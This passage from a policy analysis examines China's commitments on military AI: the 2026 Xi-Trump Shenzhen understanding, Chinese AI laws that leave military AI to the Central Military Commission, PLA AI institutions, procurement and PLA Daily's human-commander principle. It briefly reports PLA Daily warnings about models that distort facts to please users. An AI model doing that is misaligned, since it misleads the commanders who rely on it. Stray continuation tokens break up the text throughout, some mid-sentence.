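Beijing's own account contains no such agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Nothing in the article concerns military operations, and the only remarks it attributes to Trump are about bilateral relations and Taiwan. The PLA's English-language news site carried Xinhua's text and added nothing about the armed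 forces.

Xi may have agreed to what Bessent described, and Beijing may have decided not to publish it, although it published a similar promise about nuclear weapons in 2024. Or Bessent may have turned a general remark about human control into a military one. The two accounts don't contradict each other, since AI that always stays under human control would include military AI. Until China publicly confirms Bessent's version, it is safer to treat it as an American report of a conversation than as a Chinese commitment.

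Even in Bessent's wording, the limit is modest. It applies to launching an operation, so AI could presumably choose the targets after a human had given the order to begin. It covers only major operations, which leaves out a single drone strike or a clash between two patrol boats. And a human could be "involved" just by pressing a button. No army is likely to let software start a war on its own, so both countries could keep this promise without changing anything.

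It is unclear whether the AI dialogue planned for November took place. On October 8 a Bloomberg reporter asked when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning suggested asking the responsible Chinese department, according to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 (*中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*). The talks were still due on November 17, according to EconoTimes, and Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions no session.

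None of these accounts mentions PLA officers taking part in the dialogue. The September session was part of the trade talks, so officers probably did not attend it.

PLA and American officers met in Shanghai that week, from November 18 to 20, to discuss encounters between their ships and aircraft. The Chinese Defense Ministry's summary, in Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026), contains nothing about AI. If the two leaders wanted their officers to work out what human involvement means, this meeting would have been an obvious place to start, although the agenda was probably fixed long before.

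Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint peace declaration in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists agreements on UN reform, fuel supplies, keeping international courts out of their affairs, and avoiding nuclear war, but none on AI. The three countries promised talks on nuclear risks, which could cover AI in nuclear command, but set no timetable. Putin said the declaration would not force anyone to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

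Trump's attitude makes it hard to tell how far Xi would go. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reported that Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, while Xi called for cooperation on safety. Xi risks little by calling for human control as long as the other side refuses to negotiate the details. The two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship, and Ng expected them to meet again in Miami in December. A sentence on military AI in a plan that both governments published would be much better evidence than a television interview.

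On November 21, two days after the Shenzhen meeting, the governments meeting in Geneva decided to start work on rules for autonomous weapons. Decisions under the conventional weapons treaty require consensus, so China could have blocked this one. It did not, which fits its long-standing support in principle for a binding rule. But the negotiators will have to define the weapons they want to regulate. If they adopt China's five characteristics, the PLA will lose almost nothing, and China can block any other definition.

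### The commitments compared

| Commitment | Form | Object | Is the PLA named? | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN papers, 2018 and 2022 | Negotiating position | Autonomous weapons with all five characteristics | No | None |
| Position paper, 2021 | Policy paper | Prudence; human control of weapons | No | None |
| Hague call to action, 2023 | Political declaration | Responsible military use of AI | No | None |
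| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | Leaders' statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No, but only the PLA could break it | None |
| Arms control white paper, 2025 | Government policy | Much the same as in 2021 | Not as the party bound by the AI principles | None |
| Li Chijiang in Spain, February 2026 | Official's speech | Human control of weapons; no AI arms race | Only China's armed forces in general | "Policy transparency", with no details |
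| Defense Ministry, March 2026 | Spokesperson's remark | Human-led military AI | No sign of it | None |
| AI dialogue and channel, September 2026 | Understanding between governments | Talks and incident reports | No | Each side reports its own incidents |
| Crisis memorandum, September 2026 | Planned memorandum | Military crisis communications, not AI | Both militaries | None announced |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Leaders' understanding, as Bessent described it | Launch of major military operations | Not in Beijing's account | None announced |
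| UN decision, November 2026 | Decision to start work on rules | Autonomous weapons, still to be defined | No | None yet |

None of these promises sets a limit on development. The 2021 paper calls for prudence in developing military AI, and Xi and Biden used similar words in Lima, but no text caps computing power or names a kind of model that the PLA may not train. Li's promise to stay out of an arms race comes closest in spirit, but he did not say how it would be measured, and he said in the same speech that China would keep building AI into its forces.

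The exchange on testing models before release might one day lead to firmer commitments for commercial labs. It suits an army less well, because a military lab can use a model without releasing it.

In its 2018 position paper, China also warned against prejudging the talks in ways that could hold back AI technology. At the 2022 Party Congress, Xi, who commands the PLA, called for faster development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces", as Yuan reports. That instruction is much more specific than anything he has told foreign leaders about restraint.

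## What Chinese AI law covers and what it leaves out

A promise to a foreign government changes what happens in a Chinese laboratory only if a domestic rule or order carries it out. China already has many rules on AI, but few mention the army. Those that do mostly leave military AI to the Central Military Commission (CMC). The rest cover things the army doesn't do, or come from ministries it doesn't obey.

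### Services offered to the public

The best-known Chinese AI rules are the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023). Article 2 applies them to anyone who offers the public in China a service that uses generative AI to produce text, pictures, audio or video. It excludes companies, universities, research institutes and other organizations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China.

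Article 2 doesn't mention the PLA, but the measures apply only to services offered to the public. They don't cover a model that helps staff officers write plans, or a language model that a police bureau uses to search its case files. They probably would cover a chatbot on the bureau's website that answers questions about residence permits.

The measures also leave out much more than the military. A commercial lab could train the most capable model in the country and have no obligations under them, as long as it kept the model for its own researchers. For anyone worried about the models themselves, regardless of who owns them, this should be at least as concerning as the army's exclusion.

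Suppose a company trains one model and sells it both as a public chatbot and to an army command that runs it on its own machines. The measures cover the chatbot. The company must train it on lawfully obtained data and explain the data's source, scale and type to inspectors. These duties partly affect the army's copy, since both come from the same training run. But the measures mostly concern content, privacy and intellectual property. They don't limit how much compute a lab may use or how capable its models may be, so extending them to the PLA would not limit AI development.

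The MPS, but not the MSS, is one of the seven bodies that issued the measures. Article 16 gives the police part of the supervision, and Article 19 requires companies to give supervisors technical and data support. The MPS therefore regulates companies whose products it may want to buy, under rules that don't cover its own internal systems. It could be good at enforcing a limit on those companies, because it can find out what they have, but it would have little reason to support a limit that held back its own tools.

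### Military data and military networks

Two broader laws do name the CMC. The Data Security Law covers nearly all data handling in mainland China, including the handling of data used to train AI. Article 54 leaves the protection of military data to the CMC. In *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), a translation published by Stanford University's DigiChina project, the CMC does this "according to provisions separate from this Law". But in the Chinese original, printed below the translation, the CMC writes separate measures *on the basis of* the law (依据本法).

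The Chinese text of the law, which is the authoritative version, makes the Central Military Commission (CMC) responsible for writing the army's data rules, and those rules should follow the law's principles. The English wording treats the rules as separate from the law. The practical difference is small, because no ministry can overrule what the CMC writes.

Article 80 of the NPC Standing Committee's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025) likewise leaves the security of military networks to the CMC. The amended law, in force since January 2026, also contains a new article on AI, Article 20, which Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law, highlighting safe AI development* (2025) presented as a framework for AI safety and development. Under Article 20, the state supports research on algorithms, builds up training data and computing power, improves ethical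 norms and strengthens risk monitoring. The article places no specific duty on any laboratory, so the PLA would have no duty under it even if Article 80 did not exist.

Both military clauses cover only the protection of data and networks, not what the army does with AI. The CMC could fulfill Article 54 with a regulation on encrypting its databases, which would barely affect work on autonomous weapons.

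Neither law exempts the police or the intelligence service as institutions. Article 38 of the Data Security Law allows state bodies to collect and use data only within their legal duties, and Article 49 provides for punishing officials whose agencies fail to protect it. But Article 35 also lets the security services obtain data to protect national security or investigate crimes, after "strict approval procedures" that the law leaves to other state rules. A company that refuses to cooperate faces a fine of up to 500,000 yuan. Article 35 does not address whether the police may train AI on the data they collect. The law probably does more to supply the security services with data than to restrict what they build with it.

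### Ethics reviews

China's ethics rules come closer to limiting development. They apply to research as well as finished products, and a review committee can refuse a project or stop one that is under way.

In September 2023 ten bodies, including the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission, issued general rules for reviewing the ethics of scientific research, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). Organizations doing sensitive AI research must set up an ethics committee of at least seven people. For seven especially risky kinds of research, a panel of outside experts must also check the committee's approval. One of the seven kinds is the development of highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health. That category would seem to include drones that pick their own targets.

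The CMC commission's signature doesn't mean that the PLA has accepted ethics reviews of its autonomous weapons. The rules place responsibility on universities, research institutes, hospitals, companies and similar organizations. Provincial authorities and State Council ministries arrange the expert panels, so a PLA laboratory would have no military body to apply to. The Ministry of Science and Technology sent the rules to provincial and State Council departments and other "relevant units", without naming the army. The commission may have signed mainly because the rules also cover experiments on people and animals, which military hospitals and universities conduct. Still, its signature shows that part of the CMC can join civilian ministries in issuing a public rule about research.

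The rules written specifically for AI lack that signature. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other bodies issued a trial version in spring 2026. GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* (2026) lists the issuing bodies, which include the central bank and the agriculture ministry but no part of the CMC and neither of the security ministries. The August 2025 draft, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), does not list them either.

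Neither version exempts military or security work. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), the final measures apply to AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to such things as human dignity, public order, life and health. The lack of an exemption makes little difference to the PLA, because the ministries that wrote the measures could not have bound it anyway.

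It matters more for the defense conglomerates. Article 22 requires large state-owned companies under the central government, which include the conglomerates, to submit their riskiest AI projects to a State Council department for expert review. The article also covers research institutes directly under central Party and state bodies, so it appears to cover a Ministry of Public Security laboratory. On paper, a conglomerate building a highly autonomous targeting system needs approval from an ethics committee and a second review by experts a civilian department has chosen.

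Weapons projects probably do not go through this process. An applicant has to submit its research plan, funding sources, algorithms and data sources, and register the project on a national platform, which would be hard to reconcile with the duty to keep defense secrets. Article 35 also lets departments apply special rules in their own fields, if those rules fit the spirit of the measures.

Even if a review took place, it might not restrain much, because the developer's own committee normally conducts the first one. The final measures also require less than the draft, which would have made applicants assess the risks of misuse and abuse. Applicants now have to assess only the risks of the expected application. In May 2026 the industry ministry launched a pilot program for the reviews. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) gave algorithmic discrimination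 and emotional dependence as examples of the risks behind the program, which suggests that the officials in charge are thinking about consumers rather than weapons.

### The planned AI law

China has no general law on AI, but scholars have published drafts of one, and two of them treat the army differently.

A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, wrote the draft translated in DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). It has no exclusion for the military. It would create a National AI Office and a "negative list" of risky AI products and services that nobody could develop without a permit. This list looks more like a limit on development than anything else in these texts. But Article 12 only requires "military-related departments" to cooperate with the office according to their own responsibilities.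 It doesn't give the office any power over them, so a general who wanted to build something on the negative list could argue that the permit system applied only to civilians.

The other draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), would exempt military AI, leaving its development and use to separate CMC regulation. This clause goes further than those in the data and cybersecurity laws because it covers AI itself and not only data protection. State bodies, presumably including the police and the MSS, would have to comply with the law and could use AI decisions only as a reference when taking administrative action.

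The draft also excludes scientific research and free, open-source AI. Both exclusions would help the army indirectly, because a PLA unit can download an open model without asking anyone, and a lab could describe a large experimental training run as research. The draft requires developers of general-purpose AI to assess safety and report the results, but it is unclear how much of that requirement would still apply given the exclusions.

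Neither draft is official. The government now plans its own law, although its announcements differ in how definite they are. In March 2026 the legislature's Standing Committee promised only further research on AI legislation in a report, according to China Daily. Wu Zeng, a vice-minister of justice, said that work on a comprehensive law for the "healthy development" of AI would speed up that year, Huanqiu reported. The State Council put the same goal on its 2026 agenda, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). In July the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, spoke of speeding up the AI law, according to a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree.

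None of these announcements mentions the army. The official law will probably contain a clause like Article 54, since the data and cybersecurity laws both have one and Zhang and colleagues copied the approach. The State Council's agenda also lists computing power as an area where legislation should improve. A cap on training runs would fit there, but there is no sign that the State Council is considering one.

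### Rules that could cover both sides

If China did want to bind the army and the civilian labs with one limit, it would have several instruments to choose from.

| Instrument | Whom it could reach | Could outsiders read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule from civilian ministries | Companies, universities and state firms, but not the PLA | Usually |
| CMC regulation | The PLA and the People's Armed Police; suppliers only through their contracts | Sometimes, or only a news summary |
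| Joint decree of the State Council and the CMC | Both hierarchies, including the police, the MSS and the defense conglomerates | Yes, if they publish it |
| Law of the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Everyone, unless a clause leaves the army to the CMC | Yes, and usually the draft too |
| Party directive | Everyone | Only if the Party publishes it |

A CMC regulation alone would not be enough to cap training runs, because a conglomerate or a commercial lab could train a model and deliver it to the military.

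A joint decree, like the drone rules of 2023, would close that gap. The State Council and the CMC issued another joint decree in 2025 to protect important military-industrial facilities. Xi signed the order as CMC chairman, and Premier Li Qiang signed a State Council decree, according to Xinhua's *Xi signs order on protection of military-industrial facilities* (2025). Its 51 articles cover sites used to research, produce, test or store important weapons and equipment, and they expressly include data centers. The State Council and the CMC have therefore already written joint rules for some of the facilities where military AI is likely to be trained.

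However, those rules do nearly the opposite of what a foreign government would want. They set up protection zones around the sites, bar anyone from entering without permission, and ban photography, filming and sketching. Violators can face criminal punishment. If China agreed to let inspectors into such a data center, it would have to authorize the visit under this decree or amend the decree.

A national law could impose duties on both soldiers and companies, as the mobilization law does. But if it left the details to the Central Military Commission (CMC), the law could be published without the details that matter.

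Some Party directives are public. In 2022 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued opinions on the ethics of science, and Xinhua published them in full. The 2023 ethics rules cite those opinions as part of their basis, and the notice that introduced the rules records the consent of the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission. Outsiders can sometimes infer an unpublished Party decision from the public rules that follow it. But a directive that only told a few laboratories to stop something might not lead to any public rules.

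### Does an exemption mean no rules?

Articles 54 and 80 give the CMC the job of making rules for military data and networks, so neither implies that the PLA can do whatever it likes with them. Armies also have their own reasons to regulate AI. A commander doesn't want software that leaks plans to the enemy or fires on friendly troops, and can punish a subordinate who deploys it. Some military rules may well be stricter than any that a chatbot company faces.

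But neither clause proves that the CMC has written good rules, or any at all. The rules an army writes for its own benefit are likely to be about secrecy, reliability and obedience. They would require engineers to test a targeting system thoroughly and keep it off the internet, but they would not stop engineers from building one that a foreign country might find threatening.

Chinese law does not tightly restrain civilian AI development either. A company that follows every rule described here may train as large a model as it can afford, although an ethics committee might object to some uses. For someone who wants a limit on development, the main problem is that Chinese law does not yet contain one from which the PLA could be exempted.

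A rival government still cannot rely on military rules it cannot read, but China could partly fix this without revealing secrets. The Central Military Commission could publish the title and scope of its rules on AI, or name the office that approves exceptions. This would give foreigners something specific to ask about, though it would not prove compliance.

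## The Central Military Commission's own AI apparatus

Chinese law mostly leaves military AI to the Central Military Commission (CMC), so any limit on it would have to pass through the CMC's offices. No single office there seems to be in charge of AI. One office funds early research, another oversees weapons purchases, two large institutions do much of the science, and a force created in 2024 runs the networks. If Xi Jinping wanted to restrain the PLA's AI, he would have to send the order to all of them.

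### Who pays, buys and builds

The CMC's Science and Technology Commission, which co-signed the 2023 ethics rules, looks for technologies the PLA doesn't have yet and funds early work on them. One of its directors described AI as a chance to overtake more advanced armies. That makes the commission an odd choice to enforce a limit on AI, though it probably knows better than most which laboratories are working on what.

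The Equipment Development Department plans which weapons the PLA develops and supervises how the forces buy and test them. The army, navy and other services do much of the buying themselves. The department could probably block a new missile, but it would find it harder to track every piece of software a service pays for.

The Academy of Military Science reports directly to the CMC. It writes doctrine, and since absorbing six technical institutes in 2017 it has also done laboratory research, including on AI. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC's Adaptation of Open Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes*, the academy's experts see generative AI as a way to influence narratives and undermine an enemy's morale. In 2024 researchers from the academy and elsewhere described ChatBIT, a military chatbot they had built on Llama. The American company Meta had released Llama for download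 on terms that forbid military use. A cap on large training runs would not have stopped the researchers, because Meta had already trained the underlying model.

The National University of Defense Technology trains many of the PLA's engineers and does research on its own supercomputers. Its scholars differ in their attitudes to AI. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the American research organization RAND, quote a professor at the university who wants the PLA to open a new "generational gap" with the armed forces of developed countries. They also quote a group at the university that warns of an arms race in AI weapons, though its example is an unnamed "hegemonic country", presumably the United States.

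The newest of these bodies is the Information Support Force. In February 2024 Stokes told the congressional commission that the Strategic Support Force, which handled space, cyber and electronic warfare, appeared to control most of the PLA's resources and authority for developing AI. Xi abolished the Strategic Support Force two months later. The Information Support Force took over the networks that connect the PLA's units, and two other new forces took cyber and space operations. Outsiders don't know which of the three inherited the AI work, or whether they split it.

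The PLA's spending on AI is also uncertain. Outside estimates put it at $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion a year, but they date from 2021 and cannot fully account for secret programs.

Most of the changes in 2025 and 2026 have been in personnel. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) cites an estimate that, amid the purges, barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts had a permanent holder. *PLA Watch #18* (Asia Society, 2026) reports that the turnover had reached military research organizations by April. On December 3, China Radio International's Hindi service reported that the CMC had issued measures to improve how it selects and appoints personnel. An acting director can carry out an order to stop a particular project, but may not want to decide alone which projects an order to stop "dangerous AI" covers.

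### What intelligentized warfare asks of AI

"Intelligentized warfare" is the PLA's name for war in which AI does much of the work of finding targets, comparing options and steering machines. Wang and colleagues describe it as the last of three stages. An army first acquires modern weapons, then connects them so that they produce data. Once there is more data than people can handle, the army needs AI to sort it and to automate some of the weapons. Stokes writes that China decided in 2020 to pursue all three at once.

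The idea of intelligentized warfare is now well established. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) describes how the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, published by the PLA's National Defense University, made it the main model of future conflict. *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026) reports that Xi told a Politburo study session on July 30, 2026, that the PLA should "gradually build an intelligent military system".

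Much of the PLA's writing on AI is about the "kill chain", the series of steps between noticing a target and destroying it. Suppose a satellite picks up a ship. Someone has to work out whether it is a destroyer or a tanker, keep track of it, choose a weapon, fire, and check whether the weapon hit. Each step takes time, and the ship keeps moving. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-linked journals and newspapers, published between January 2024 and July 2025. The articles proposed using AI to speed up the individual steps, combine information from different kinds of sensors, coordinate groups of machines, and move data faster. They also proposed using it for logistics, such as forecasting aircraft fuel needs.

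Few of these tasks require a frontier model. A program that recognizes ships in satellite pictures or predicts when an engine will fail can be small, so a cap on training runs above 10^27 operations would not affect it. The cap would matter more for the general-purpose models that draft plans and summarize intelligence. Some PLA scholars are also interested in more powerful systems. *Reflections on warfare brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), published in the army's official newspaper, PLA Daily, discusses artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things a person can. Rong and Hu both work at the National Defense University, which trains the PLA's most senior commanders.

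Wang and colleagues found that PLA researchers also worry about obstacles that have little to do with computing power, such as officers who don't understand AI and a lack of real data, particularly on underwater conditions and complex air combat. Such complaints aren't new. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* examined 59 articles from 2020 to 2022 in which Chinese defense experts discussed the difficulties of developing and deploying military AI. If data is the main bottleneck, a compute cap would slow the PLA less than the cap's supporters hope.

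### From a grant to a command post

No public record follows a PLA AI project all the way from a grant into service, but the likely route can be pieced together. On that route, a system that drafts battle plans for the staff of a theater command, one of the PLA's five regional headquarters, would pass six points where someone could stop or restrict it.

| Stage | Who could impose a limit | What the limit might be | What could escape it |
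|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Xi and the CMC | Leave such systems out of the PLA's plans | Work that a laboratory starts on its own |
| Research grant | Science and Technology Commission | A cap on model size, or a duty to register large training runs | Research with other funding |
| Prototype | Equipment Development Department and the services | Conditions in the contract | Purchases too small for anyone in Beijing to review |
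| Testing | Equipment Development Department | Refusal to approve the system | Prototypes that a unit uses before approval |
| Use | The CMC and its Joint Staff Department | A rule on which decisions a human must make | An officer who approves whatever the system suggests |
| Update | Whoever maintains the software | A new test whenever the model changes | Updates that nobody reports |

A development limit would work best in the first three stages, before a trained model exists. A use limit can take effect later, but it would then depend on officers in dozens of headquarters instead of a few offices in Beijing.

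The prototype stage moves quickly. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Most of the requests they examined on command, intelligence and targeting had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting. An annual review would miss many such projects. The collection contains no requests for major weapons and no classified requests, and it doesn't record which prototypes worked or reached a unit.

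Testing looks like the most natural place for a limit because the PLA already has a procedure for it. Regulations that the CMC issued in 2022 require new equipment to go through performance tests, a check on whether the design meets its specifications, operational tests, approval for service, and further assessment once units have it. In his July 2026 speech, Xi also called for "rigorous combat-oriented test and evaluation". But a planning system could pass all of these tests and still be dangerous, for example if it consistently recommended striking first. The department would have to add tests for that, and it would need support from someone above it to do so.

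Software also keeps changing after approval. If engineers replace the model inside the planning system with a much more capable one, the officers it advises may still see the same screen.

### The PLA's own rules

The PLA does not appear to have published an ethics code for AI or rules on how its staff may use generative AI. By contrast, China's civilian government issued guidelines in October 2025 that cover tasks such as drafting replies to questions from the public. They appear in English in CSET's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*.

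The PLA may have unpublished rules on AI, since the CMC often releases only a summary of its regulations. In January 2026, for instance, Xi signed regulations on military theory, the PLA's research into how to fight. Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate regulations on military theory work* (2026) lists their subjects, which include research plans, release procedures and the registration and sharing of work. The regulations took effect on March 1, less than six weeks after the announcement. The CMC could make a rule on AI in the same way. Since the regulations already cover registering research, requiring laboratories to register large training runs would be a modest extension. Without some such requirement, the CMC itself might not know whether its laboratories were obeying a cap.

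The disciplinary rules that took effect on January 1, 2026 are more forceful. They are part of a crackdown on corruption and aim partly to eradicate "fake combat capabilities", according to The Star's *Chinese military issues new rules to 'prioritise strict political discipline'* (2025). An officer who reports that a drone can find targets by itself when it can't would presumably risk punishment. That discourages exaggeration, but it also pushes officers to produce AI that works, which is the opposite of what a foreign government would want from a restraint commitment.

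PLA authors discuss how AI can fail. In June 2026 PLA Daily warned about models that distort facts to please their users, as Liu reported in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*. Such a model could reinforce a general's existing belief that an attack will succeed. Wang and colleagues describe an army research institute's framework for rating how vulnerable the PLA's AI systems are to attack. They also describe an article by Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College that calls for clear accountability when officers use AI. These are proposals, though the CMC could turn them into orders fairly easily.

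Wang and colleagues also found little discussion of AI that acts outside human control, the risk that AI could escalate a conflict, or AI's role in spreading weapons of mass destruction. This weakens the hope that the PLA would hold back out of fear of losing control, because a general is unlikely to refuse a project over a danger that his own researchers rarely mention. However, PLA Daily articles from 2023 did raise both loss of control and unintended escalation, and classified papers may contain more sensitive discussions. Wang and colleagues treat the gaps as possible blind spots and suggest them as topics for talks between the two countries.

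Even a simple internal ban would need careful wording. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, a study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence, notes that Chinese sources often use the term "large models" (大模型), which also covers non-generative models. A CMC order restricting "large models" might therefore unintentionally cover image-recognition software, while one restricting "generative AI" could miss a targeting system. The PLA also seems undecided about how far to rely on generative models. Cheung and Lau (2025) found in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* that the PLA is adopting DeepSeek's models while Chinese institutions still debate their use.

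### How often PLA Daily insists on a human commander

The closest thing to a public rule is PLA Daily's often-repeated principle that AI may advise but a human commander decides. An article on New Year's Eve 2024 described AI as "a tool guided by human judgment", according to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025).

Jaehwan Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, measured how often the paper does this. He used keywords to select about 57,000 articles that dealt with AI, command or Party control from more than 145,000 published between January 2018 and June 2026. He then searched their full text for combinations of terms and nearby phrases. He counted an article as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly left the final decision, or the responsibility for it, to a human.

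Lim found 45 such articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025, a 3.4-fold increase. Over the same period, articles mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513, so the share with an affirmation rose from 4.7 to 6.1 percent. Articles connecting AI with command roughly tripled, so the affirmation became only slightly more common among them. Most of the increase reflects the paper's growing coverage of AI and command.

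PLA Daily prints nothing without official approval, so the counts are good evidence of the PLA's public position, which has persisted through years of growing enthusiasm for AI. Lim acknowledges that they can't show what officers privately believe. They also can't show what happens in a command post, where the PLA could let a machine choose the targets even while printing the principle three times a week, as it did in 2025.

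A keyword search might count an article that criticized the American army for leaving humans out of decisions the same as one that told Chinese officers what to do. The rise also has more than one possible explanation. An army may repeat a rule because everybody accepts it, or because some officers have begun to rely on the machine.

The paper's reasons are more encouraging. It argues that only a human can bear responsibility for war, and it uses terms about commanders and battlefields well over 20 times as often as terms about Party control. Officers may not need much pressure to follow a rule that protects their own importance. But the rule doesn't limit how powerful the AI can be.

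Lim also counted about 340 articles on AI and the quality or management of data. PLA Daily separately discusses officers who falsify reports, but Lim found no article on whether officers frightened by the purges might feed false reports into military AI. A limit on AI that relied on units to report their own projects would also be vulnerable to false reporting.

### AI in command

PLA scientists have reportedly built an AI commander that responds to surprises in place of human commanders during simulations of whole campaigns. According to CASAWI's *World's First AI Military Commander Developed and Confined in a Chinese Lab*, the system has not left the laboratory, and humans keep command authority at headquarters. At the front, however, drones and robot dogs are getting more freedom to move and fire.

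Other projects are closer to use. A Chinese military language model released in 2023 helps with planning, assigning forces and analyzing intelligence, according to China: Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*. One request that Probasco and colleagues found was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Nobody could approve every movement of that many aircraft, so the human would have to give general instructions and let the software work out the rest.

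Some PLA authors want more automation. In August 2026, Bloomberg described an article by Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads a PLA engineering university, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Zhu wrote that algorithms should work out the best plans and that AI should automate decisions in real time. This is hard to reconcile with PLA Daily's principle, unless Zhu meant only minor decisions. Another article in the same issue, partly by scholars from the National University of Defense Technology, instead proposed strengthening joint human-machine decision-making. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, had already found PLA writers who expected AI to share command with human officers.

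Analysts disagree about what China's leaders want from military AI. Probasco and her colleagues think the leaders distrust their own chain of command and hope AI will make up for inexperienced officers. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarizes their argument. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* adds that the leaders might also turn to AI as a safeguard against disloyal officers. Lim found almost no support in PLA Daily for replacing commanders with AI, but a newspaper that generals read would be unlikely to publish a plan to replace them. The two kinds of evidence don't really conflict, because a system can choose the three options a general sees and still leave the final decision to the general, as the principle requires.

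Foreign wars may push the PLA toward more automation. After the American and Israeli campaign against Iran in 2026, PLA Daily urged faster integration of AI, as Liu reported in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*. Nuclear weapons are a partial exception. Yuan reports that Chinese analysts still have fairly little trust in AI in this area and emphasize human intervention.

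Stokes expected the PLA to bring AI into command in three steps. It would use AI first to disrupt an enemy's communications, and then to control its own units and weapons in battle. It would use AI for strategic and political decisions only much later, if at all, because the technology is immature and the Party insists on tight control. The experiments reported so far mostly belong to the second step, while Xi's 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and the understanding that Scott Bessent described concern the third.

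## The arms industry and its commercial suppliers

Companies and universities develop much of the AI that the PLA orders. A cap on what commercial labs may train would restrain the PLA only as far as it depends on those labs. The evidence suggests that a cap would work only for large general-purpose models, and mostly for ones that don't exist yet. It would barely affect drones, target recognition or much of the other AI that the PLA buys.

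### The conglomerates and their supervisors

Five state-owned groups come up repeatedly in Chinese military AI. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) makes radars and command systems. China North Industries Group Corporation (NORINCO) makes tanks and other weapons for ground forces, and Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC) makes military aircraft. China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC) and China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation (CASIC) both make missiles. CASC also owns the company that makes the Rainbow series of armed drones.

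CETC is probably the most important of the five for AI. It has dozens of semi-autonomous research institutes and hundreds of commercial subsidiaries, according to CSET. One institute, in Nanjing, advertises products that help officers make decisions and won a $5.1 million contract for a system to collect and use large amounts of data.

Two civilian agencies supervise the arms groups. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission holds the state's shares, and the State Administration for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense regulates the defense industry. The second agency is part of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which led the 2026 ethics measures for AI and also oversees the "Seven Sons of National Defense", seven universities that do weapons research. So the arms industry has much closer ties to a civilian AI regulator than the PLA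 does.

The ethics measures as written cover the conglomerates' riskiest AI projects, but they probably aren't applied to their weapons. Outsiders couldn't easily check this, because a committee's refusal would also be secret. The rules for public chatbots would apply to a CETC subsidiary that offered one, but not to the institute in Nanjing.

### Who wins the contracts

CSET collected 2,857 contract awards that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. It included anything that might involve AI or autonomy, from language models to drones and virtual reality trainers. The contracts went to 1,560 organizations, and CSET looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more.

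| Kind of supplier | Disclosed value of contracts | Average disclosed value | A leading winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | $747,340 | CETC, 90 contracts |
| Companies that declare no state owner | $100.8 million | $170,048 | iFlytek Digital, 20 contracts |
| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | $161,438 | Chinese Academy of Sciences, 92 contracts |

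State-owned companies won about 63 percent of the disclosed money. Companies without a declared state owner won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but their contracts were much smaller. Some of these companies are less private than they look, and CSET assumes that many have informal or hidden ties to the state.

An earlier CSET study, from 2021, found that most of the PLA's AI equipment suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010. It used a much smaller sample of 343 contracts, as Stokes told the congressional commission. The two studies are compatible because most suppliers are private firms, but the old state groups get the big orders.

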